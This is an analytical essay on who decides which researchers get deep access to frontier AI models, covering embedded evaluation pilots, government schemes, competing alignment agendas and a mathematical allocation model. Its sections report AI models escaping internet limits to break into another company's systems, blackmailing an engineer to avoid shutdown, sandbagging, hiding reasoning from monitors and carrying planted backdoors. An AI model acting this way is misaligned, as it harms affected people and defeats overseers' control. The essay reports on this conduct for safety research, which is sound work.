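# The diversification argument for several independent brokers of access to frontier AI models

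## Who decides which researchers can study frontier models, and the argument for several deciders

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it consists of experiments on AI models, and the results matter most for the most capable models, called frontier models. These are usually closed, meaning that the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not release the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Outside researchers can therefore study a closed model only as far as somebody permits. The diversification argument holds that, because nobody knows which lines of alignment research will succeed, several independent bodies should each hold a share of access to frontier models and award it on their own judgement. That would prevent any single body's beliefs from determining what the field can try.

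No system of several independent access brokers appears to exist for frontier AI models, so the evidence for and against one has to come from mathematical models, neighbouring fields such as research funding, and the access programmes that developers and governments set up in 2026 for other purposes.

An allocator is any body that decides who gets access to a model, whether a developer, a government, a funder or a broker. An access broker is an allocator that stands between developers and outside researchers and distributes access among the researchers. Plural brokers are several such bodies, each with its own share of access and the right to award it without the others' consent. An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own theory of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In one agenda, interpretability, researchers try to read a model's internal computations to find out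 what the model is doing. In another, they look for the points in training at which a model learns to deceive, and try to change the training there. The two agendas require quite different things from a developer, so a decision about who gets access is also, to some degree, a decision about which agendas to support.

### What access consists of

Model access means what a researcher may do with a model, and it comes in degrees. At the most limited level, the researcher types prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. Most outside testing of frontier models has gone little further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators have typically tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) through a programming interface, without seeing the systems in which the developer builds and uses the model.

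A developer can give researchers deeper access by removing some of the layers between them and the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's practice. By default, testers get models that OpenAI plans to publish or that are ready for production. When an evaluation requires it, they also get deeper access, such as early checkpoints and "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. Some testers have also received the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This can matter a great deal for alignment, because a model that deliberately underperforms on a test may give an answer that looks like an honest mistake, and the intention may be visible only in its reasoning.

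Researchers who have a model's weights, or a controlled interface to them, can inspect its internal activity and fine-tune it, meaning train it further to see how its behaviour changes. Developers of open-weight models give everyone this access, while developers of closed models choose who gets it. Research on open models is only a partial substitute for access to closed ones, because some questions concern behaviour that appears in the most capable systems or depends on how a particular company trains and monitors its models.

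Training history is a further layer, made up of the sequence of checkpoints, the training data, and records of what the model tried and what the training rewarded. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that tests of the final checkpoint miss much of the danger. It gives three reasons: a model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident that a test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

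The deepest level of access in use is the embedded assessment, which Charnock and colleagues define as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically from a desk in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work onsite in nuclear power and banking. In AI the practice dates from March 2026, when one staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

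### Why somebody has to choose

Many people can query copies of a model at once, so little besides computing cost limits shallow access. Access becomes scarce as it gets deeper, mostly because resources other than the model run short.

Access is limited first by the developer's staff time. Staff have to draft the agreement, explain the internal tools, answer questions and review the report before publication, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this may slow or displace other work for both the developer and the researchers. They suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company liaison, which would reduce this work but hardly eliminate it. Computing power also severely limits some experiments. When OpenAI prepared to release its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. It asked outside assessors to review that work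 rather than repeat it, reasoning that few organisations outside the major companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

Onsite access also requires a secure workspace and trust in the people who use it, because they see sensitive material, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues list mitigations that all take time or money: supervision, physical separation from unrelated work, limits on what visitors may carry out, personnel vetting, and cooling-off periods before an assessor may take certain jobs. Most of this spending comes before the research starts and hardly depends on how long the team stays, so it is a fixed cost of access.

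Researchers can also lack access and staff, even when a company has every reason to take their investigation seriously. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

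### Developers as allocators

As of late 2026, the developer of a frontier model makes the initial decision about which researchers can study it. The clearest case is the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase. The company had promised more in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, followed a pledge by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and offered independent evaluators "employee-like access".

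Apollo's pilot is the largest on record so far. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) the plan is for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months on one broad question, whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, splits the question into four claims for Apollo to check, and the claims show why depth of access matters:

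- Training did not reward subversion. Nobody can check this without checkpoints, training data and records of how the developer intervened in training.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out. This needs the models themselves and the computing power to attack them hard.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Only the company's own monitoring records can bear on that.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. This calls for access to the reasoning and to the monitors that are supposed to read it.

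For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, as well as conversations with researchers. Apollo is to publish two reports.

METR's assignment is narrower in subject, but METR has more freedom within it. Its job is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can sample checkpoints from that run, read records of the model's attempts and the monitors' findings, and set its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second exercise to test the monitors.

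Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals with its own software. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed access terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to assess whether the tests OpenAI runs on its models after the main training catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought, as well as selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents.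 Both sides intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

Under those terms, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models.

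Transluce, however, keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings. These rights make a refusal visible, and perhaps embarrassing, but they don't let anyone outside OpenAI reverse it.

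OpenAI's control extends to conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a list of employees pre-approved to speak with the assessors in Apollo's pilot. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

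OpenAI also influenced the research questions. Two months before the pilots, it published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Critics say the resulting scope is too narrow, and Apollo has since complained that OpenAI narrowed its assignment further, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

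Developers other than OpenAI also keep these powers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Although several developers already allocate access, each has a monopoly over its own models. An organisation that OpenAI turned down could try Anthropic, but this would not help if its question was about how OpenAI trains and monitors its systems. Having several brokers would matter most in such cases, because a researcher refused by one could still reach the same model through another.

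### Governments as allocators

In 2026 the United States government began to take part in these decisions. Executive Order 14409, issued that June, sets up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber attack and defence. According to Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers to give it access to the model for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", a designation that gives critical infrastructure firms early access.

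Liu has two complaints about the order, both about the quality of an allocator's decisions. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and also rules on whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The government has also published no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether a firm is eligible. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the standards, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. These changes would make a single allocator better informed and easier to hold to account, and would be a cheaper alternative to adding more allocators.

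Reports in July suggested that the government's role had grown beyond early access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC story that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a programme called Gold Eagle. Until then the developers had chosen for themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing, which controlled access to its cybersecurity model Mythos, and OpenAI through a similar scheme called Daybreak. According to the story, both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed. It is hard to tell from outside how free a company would be to refuse, because the story rests on two unnamed people and the order itself applies only to developers who take part.

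Even on the White House's account, though, this second decider differs from the kind the diversification argument calls for. If the developer picks the partners and the government must then approve them, each additional decider can only shorten the list. Several independent brokers would have the opposite effect, because any one of them could grant access from its own share. The number of bodies involved in a decision is therefore a poor guide to how many ideas will get through.

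None of these schemes has much to do with open alignment research. The partner lists are for cyber defence, and the embedded pilots are for assessment, which means checking whether a developer's claims about its models and safeguards are true. OpenAI describes its pilots as a complement to its own safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that its work is safe. An alignment researcher with a new theory wants to find out whether the theory works, which may mean training a model differently, altering its internals or running an experiment unrelated to any claim the developer has made. The same checkpoints and desks might serve both purposes. But the 2026 pilots are evidence about what deep access requires and who controls it, and only indirect evidence about how a developer or a government would choose among research agendas.

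### The argument in five premises

No published text appears to make the whole diversification argument for model access. Its parts come from separate literatures on decisions under uncertainty, research portfolios, how groups pool their judgements, the funding of science, and outside access to AI systems. Some of the writing on access comes close. Charnock and colleagues recommend using several evaluation organisations where necessary, so that together they have the expertise for wide and technically demanding work. OpenAI gives a reason closer to the diversification argument, that independent testers bring other perspectives and protect against self-confirmation. But these are reasons to have many researchers, while the diversification argument is for having many deciders. In OpenAI's four pilots, one company decided to admit four organisations with different methods.

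Put together from its parts, the argument has five premises.

1. Nobody can say with confidence which alignment agendas will succeed.
2. Access should therefore go to several agendas and not only to the one that looks best.
3. A single allocator will not spread access well.
4. Several independent allocators will spread it better.
5. The gain from the better spread exceeds the cost of having several allocators.

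The conclusion is that several brokers should distribute model access. A reader can reject any of these steps, and which one they reject makes a practical difference.

Premise 1 is a claim about the present state of knowledge, and its key word is "confidence". Hardly anyone thinks every agenda has equal prospects, so the question is whether informed people's estimates of those prospects are good enough to act on.

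The inference in premise 2 relies on an unstated assumption, because uncertainty alone is no reason to diversify. A gambler who is unsure which horse will win, and cares only about expected winnings, bets everything on the horse with the highest expected return. Spreading access is worthwhile if the tenth team on an agenda adds less than the first did, or if early results from several agendas show where later access should go. The claim that alignment research meets either condition needs its own argument.

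Someone could accept the first two premises and still conclude that one wise allocator should run a varied portfolio, with a share for each promising agenda and a reserve for strange ones. Premise 3 has to rule this out, and so it moves the argument from research to institutions. The case for it starts from the allocator's prior, which is its belief, before the results are in, about how likely each agenda is to succeed. The prior affects the final ranking of proposals, but it can also shape what counts as a separate agenda, which applicants look competent, and what sort of result earns a renewal. An allocator could therefore fund variations on one idea while believing that it was spreading access widely. The 2026 pilots show at least that OpenAI had the opportunity to do this, because it published the areas for assessment and then chose the assessors, but they do not show that its choices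 were bad.

Premise 4 depends on the brokers being independent. Three brokers who trained in the same places and trust the same experts may have correlated priors, meaning their beliefs tend to be right or wrong together. They would then pass over the same research agenda. Separate offices and budgets alone do not prevent this.

The scarcity of deep access matters again for premise 5. Each broker needs people who can judge proposals, and two brokers may unknowingly pay for the same experiment. If the brokers together admit more teams than a single allocator would, the developer must vet more people, find more desks and give up more of its engineers' time before any of those teams produces a result. With more teams sharing access, each may get too little to finish anything.

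## How uncertain the success of alignment agendas is

Premise 1 is that nobody can say with confidence which alignment agendas will succeed. Whether this is true depends partly on why people are uncertain, because some kinds of uncertainty disappear once people share what they know.

### Risk, disagreement and deep uncertainty

Under ordinary risk, people know the odds. Roulette players can't predict where the ball will land, but anyone who understands the wheel knows the probability of each number. In mere disagreement, two people give different probabilities because one has seen evidence that the other hasn't. If they pool what they know, their estimates converge.

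Deep uncertainty is a situation in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would supply them. ("Model" here means an account of how the evidence bears on the outcome, not an AI model.) Under ordinary risk, everyone who saw all the evidence that anyone holds would give an agenda the same probability of success, using a model they share. Under mere disagreement, people give different probabilities today because each has seen only part of the evidence, but they would agree if they saw the rest. Under deep uncertainty, they would still give different probabilities after seeing all of it.

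Deep uncertainty about agendas' chances of success doesn't always make it hard to allocate access. Suppose some researchers give one agenda a 10% chance and others give it 40%, while all of them put a second agenda between 1% and 5%. They all still rank the first agenda above the second. Premise 1 therefore requires informed people's estimates to differ enough to change which agendas would get access.

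People may also disagree about $S$ itself. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme. They argue that a realistic intervention could promote alignment under one concept and be counterproductive under another. They trace the conflict to different views of where the danger lies and to different values. Evidence could in principle settle the disagreement about danger, but it's hard to see how an experiment could settle the one about values.

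### Five agendas and what each depends on

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reviews seven alignment techniques and the conditions under which each might fail. Four of the five agendas below come from that review, and the fifth, monitoring written reasoning, is widely used at the frontier companies.

- Training on feedback: developers train a model on judgements of its answers, which come from people or from another AI that follows written principles. The agenda depends on the judges recognising good behaviour when they see it, and on the model behaving equally well in situations that the training did not cover.
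- Scalable oversight: researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner, which works only if it is easier to argue for a truth than for a falsehood.
- Interpretability: whether researchers only read a model's internal computations or also edit them, the agenda depends on dangerous behaviour having a stable internal representation that they can find.
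- Monitoring of written reasoning: a person or a second AI reads the chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage. The agenda fails if models stop writing down the thinking that matters.
- Safety by design: some researchers want to build a different kind of system altogether. Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions but would not pursue goals. It depends on developers being able to make such a system more capable without turning it into an agent, and on their being willing to use it if it performs worse than its rivals.

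These assumptions concern different subjects. Debate relies on one about human judgement, interpretability on one about how neural networks store information, and Scientist AI on one that is partly about commercial incentives. Nobody is an expert in all these subjects, and no single experiment provides evidence about all the assumptions. To compare the prospects of debate and Scientist AI, an allocator needs an overall view of how AI will develop, which is what informed people disagree about most.

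### What surveys of researchers found

No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers how likely each agenda is to succeed. The closest is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Only 53 did, and each rated about five areas on average. They scored an area from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning how much solving its problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. An area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores.

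The top-ranked area, the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, and its promise, the product of the two, was 21.25. But only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 3, its importance would have averaged 4.33 and its promise would have been about 18.4, below the fifth-ranked area. O'Brien and colleagues say that readers should treat the results as directional.

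Specialists also graded their own fields, a problem that more responses would not fix. The researchers invited mainly people who had written key papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas in which they had personal expertise. That is a sensible way to get informed answers, but it means hardly anyone compared one field with another. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. An allocator choosing between areas learns little from this.

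AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that the alignment researchers surveyed generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. If they are right about coverage, part of the uncertainty concerns approaches that no agenda yet represents, and nobody could assign odds to those.

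Some disagreement among AI experts is much shallower. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 33% of the AI experts surveyed had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, and that most were unfamiliar with basic ideas such as scalable oversight. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about the harder parts of machine learning. Reading and conversation could resolve some of the disagreement between these groups, so a poll of AI experts in general would overstate how deep the uncertainty is. Cases where specialists knew the literature and were still surprised are better evidence of that depth.

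### The fall and partial recovery of interpretability

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train to break another model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hoped that each feature would correspond to one concept, which would make the model's internal activity readable. The technique was the interpretability community's main bet in the early 2020s.

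In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether it was useful for detecting harmful user requests from the internal activity of a Gemma model. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tried them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. They compared the method with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity.

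The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe. The team moved its effort elsewhere and speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in autoencoders.

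Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* In an accompanying post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they described being misled repeatedly by promising results that vanished once they found a strong simple method to compare against. They also said they had wanted the autoencoders to win, which makes the negative result more credible. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

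By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had announced a broader turn from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could solve directly (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team, whose long-term aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work, made a similar move and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

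An allocator who lowered their rating of interpretability in 2025 would have had good reasons, but would soon have had to reconsider. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) introduced a method that trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead researcher on this work, had also led one of the negative studies.

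A more radical reversal followed. The case for sparse autoencoders had rested on the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so that nobody could read the neurons without untangling them first. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that the field misread the evidence for this, including evidence that Cammarata had helped to produce. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, put the share with one main job at roughly 90%. (Strictly, the audits counted neuron "poles", treating a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.)

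The two figures come from different models and different tools, and Cammarata says that the second depends on where one sets the thresholds. The essay is offered as a working hypothesis, and its publisher, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, if it is even half right, informed people spent years on a technique designed for a problem that mostly did not exist. In a November 2026 reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expected some of the work to transfer to the companies' own models but regretted that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the finding applied to them. The architectures of those models are not public, so nobody can answer that question without access.

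One technique fell out of favor in 2025, but the agenda around it continued with different methods. The success of an alignment technique is generally more uncertain than the success of an agenda, and requests for access usually come from teams with a particular technique.

### Which alignment training carries over

Training on feedback has been in practical use longer than any other alignment agenda, and it has produced surprises too. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train older Claude models not to do this.

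The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three kinds of dilemma, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they instead used responses in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

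A very different dataset, made up of conversations in which the AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour on audits that the researchers had held back. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind.

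Two alignment methods could get the same score on a test but lead to very different behavior in the situations the test was meant to represent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. An allocator who compared only their blackmail rates would have had no reason to prefer either method. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

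Results in this agenda also depend on how different stages of training interact. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment training and found that they could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey still said that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently change its behaviour only in narrow settings. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues reported failures as well as successes. But if people in the same company, with the same models, still cannot count on alignment training to generalise, an outside allocator can hardly be confident that it will.

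These cases are a selected sample, because people write about surprises more often than about techniques that performed as expected. They establish that experts' rankings can be wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens.

### Are some agendas already ahead?

One objection is that the agendas are not equally unproven, so a sensible allocator would start with the better-proven ones. Feedback training is a standard part of how companies build language models, and linear probes take little compute and work very well on at least one useful task. O'Brien and colleagues found that evaluation and monitoring consistently ranked above theoretical work.

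This seems right as a claim about present models. But six of the ten top-ranked areas in the survey concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which can show that a system is dangerous without making it safer. The survey's definition of tractability also favoured work that produces results within two years, and respondents rated some deeper work, such as understanding how models reason internally, as highly important but intractable by that definition.

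The larger difficulty is that success on today's models may not predict success on later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Someone who expects future systems to resemble present ones will read the record of feedback training as strong evidence that it will keep working, while someone who expects a sharp change at higher capability will give that record little weight. They can agree on every result and still disagree about the outcome, because they have different models of how the two are connected. This is deep uncertainty as defined above. Modest uncertainty remains about which techniques improve the behaviour of current systems, and a great deal remains about which will still work when systems are much more capable.

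### Will fast results settle the matter?

Another reply to premise 1 is that the ignorance is temporary. The swings in interpretability took less than two years, and AI systems now do some of the research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked separately on 10 categories of alignment failure, such as privacy violations. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. For all 10, it found fixes that improved benchmark scores without reducing the models' capabilities. If an automated researcher can test an idea quickly and cheaply, an allocator might do better to wait for the results than to worry about its priors.

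This will probably remove much of the uncertainty about questions that have a benchmark, but it does much less for other questions. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and the benchmarks cover only known kinds of failure. *Teaching Claude Why* showed that a method can do well on a test without changing behaviour elsewhere, and an automated researcher rewarded for benchmark scores could find many such methods.

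The models also change during the research. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A favourable result for reasoning monitors on an older model may therefore already be out of date. Lindsey gives these changes as one reason to work on methods that inspect a model's internal activity, so they make that agenda more urgent while weakening reasoning monitoring. Research would eliminate the uncertainty only if results arrived faster than new models changed the question, and so far they have not.

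### What if several agendas must succeed together?

Which agenda will succeed may matter less than whether they would all fail together. Safety engineers in other fields use defence in depth, several layers of protection arranged so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. Dung and Mai think alignment needs the same approach, and give a numerical example. A single technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% risk. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failure and fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. But if the ten always fail in the same conditions, the risk is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

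On this view an allocator no longer has to look for the best technique, but it does have to know how likely the techniques are to fail together, which is more difficult than knowing each one's odds. Even if everyone agreed that each of the ten techniques had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all would fail together could be anything from zero to 10%, depending on what they have in common. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general ways of failing, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to accept the cost of safety. They tentatively concluded that many techniques share ways of failing, although with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory.

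Some experimental evidence supports the worry. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study, led by Hubinger, in which researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could fail to remove it. Developers also can't simply combine every technique they have. Feedback training and interpretability fit easily into the usual way of building language models, but Scientist AI requires a new architecture and new training methods, and nobody yet knows whether the two approaches can be combined.

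The need for several techniques therefore increases the uncertainty. It also changes what an allocator should look for, since a mediocre technique may be worth more than a good one if its failures overlap less with those of the other techniques, though few people claim to know which techniques have this property.

### What would show that the premise is false

Premise 1 would be doubtful if informed people's estimates converged and proved right. Suppose researchers from rival agendas shared all their evidence, then wrote down their own probabilities that each agenda would pass a stated test on a future model. The test would have to measure behaviour far from anything in training, for the reasons given in *Teaching Claude Why*. If the researchers ranked the agendas in nearly the same order, and the results matched that ranking over several generations of models, an allocator could rely on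 the consensus and would have little need for other allocators with different beliefs.

Agreement among forecasters would not be enough to show that they know which agendas will work. Much of the interpretability community once agreed that sparse autoencoders were worth a large investment, and a poll taken then might have been mistaken for knowledge. Accurate forecasts about one generation of models would not be enough either, because Hubinger and the optimists disagree about what happens when capabilities rise. Nobody appears to have run such a forecasting exercise, although the forecasters would need no special access to models and whoever ran the final tests would need only modest access.

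## Why access should be spread over several agendas

Not knowing which agenda will succeed is a reason to spread access only if spreading it raises the chance that at least one succeeds. That depends mostly on how much an agenda gains from more access when it already has some.

### How a research portfolio differs from a financial one

Investors diversify to reduce risk, but a body that allocates research access has much less reason to want lower risk. Owning shares in fifty companies rather than one makes an investor more likely to end up near the average, and most investors will give up some expected profit for that steadiness. Buzzacchi (2022), in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, points out that granting agencies provide public goods and need not be averse to risk in the way a fund manager is. Research also tends to have very uneven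 returns, with many projects yielding little and a few yielding a great deal. If spreading access only made results steadier, an allocator who cared about the expected result could ignore it.

A better argument for spreading access is that one success may be enough. If three teams look for a way to detect deception in AI models and one of them finds it, the only loss is the access the other two used. The goal is then to raise the chance that at least one agenda works.

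Krakovna (2017) made this argument early on for AI safety in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. She wanted research teams to start from different assumptions, for instance about how closely future AI systems would resemble present ones. Some of the work would turn out to be useless, but it would be more likely that at least one team was right. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it covered reasonable assumptions that others had left out. She therefore valued the controversial theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. Her criterion favours giving access to an unpopular agenda over a tenth team on a popular one, but it does not settle how much access each agenda should get or how unlikely an assumption can be before it stops being reasonable.

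### Twelve units of access

Suppose an allocator has 12 units of access to divide among three agendas, A, B and C. A unit might be one team's work inside a developer's offices for a month. Exactly one agenda is right, and the allocator's prior gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Access to a wrong agenda produces nothing. If the right agenda gets $x$ units, it succeeds with probability

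$$s(x) = 1 - e^{-x/4}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. This is the curve that results if each unit has a 22% chance of producing the solution, regardless of what happens with the others. Four units give the right agenda a 63% chance, eight give it 86%, and all 12 give it 95%. Each further unit adds less, because it is more likely that another unit has already found the answer. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare ways of dividing the access. The overall chance of success is

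$$P = 0.5\,s(x_A) + 0.3\,s(x_B) + 0.2\,s(x_C).$$

If all 12 units go to A, $P$ is $0.5 \times 0.950$, or 0.475. If each agenda gets four, the right one has four whichever it is, so $P$ is 0.632, even though the equal split ignores the allocator's beliefs about the odds. The twelfth unit on A adds only 0.007 to $P$, whereas the same unit would add 0.066 as the first one on B.

To find the best split, the allocator moves access between agendas until no move helps. At that point, a little more access must add the same amount to $P$ wherever it goes. For an agenda with prior $p$ and $x$ units, the gain per extra unit is the derivative of $p\,s(x)$, which is $\frac{p}{4}e^{-x/4}$. Setting the three gains equal, and dropping the common factor of a quarter, gives

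$$0.5\,e^{-x_A/4} = 0.3\,e^{-x_B/4} = 0.2\,e^{-x_C/4} = m.$$

Here $m$ is the probability that a given agenda is right and the research on it fails anyway. Because the units add up to 12, multiplying the three expressions together gives

$$m^3 = 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times e^{-3} \approx 0.0015,$$

so $m$ is about 0.114. Each agenda's share is $x = 4\ln(p/m)$, which comes to 5.9 units for A, 3.9 for B and 2.2 for C. The chance of success is $1 - 3m$, or 0.657. An allocator who can only hand out whole units would do practically as well with six, four and two.

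Most of the improvement comes from spreading access at all. Going from A alone to an equal split adds 0.157 to the chance of success, and adjusting the shares to the odds adds only another 0.025.

The mathematics comes from submarine hunting. In 1946 Bernard Koopman wrote up work for the US Navy on how to divide a search between two areas when the target might be in either. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) extends his result to any number of areas and derives the total effort below which a given area should get none. In the running example, A should get everything if the allocator has no more than about two units, and C should get nothing until the total passes about 5.3. So even with diminishing returns, an allocator with very little access should give it all to the agenda it thinks most promising.

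Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, derived the same kind of split for scientists choosing between two methods. In his example, chemists agree on the more promising way to find a molecule's structure. Being rational, they all use it, and the problem remains unsolved. His formula gives the advantage a method would need to justify everyone using it. With 12 units and the curve above, A would have to be about 20 times as probable as its nearest rival to justify giving it all the access.

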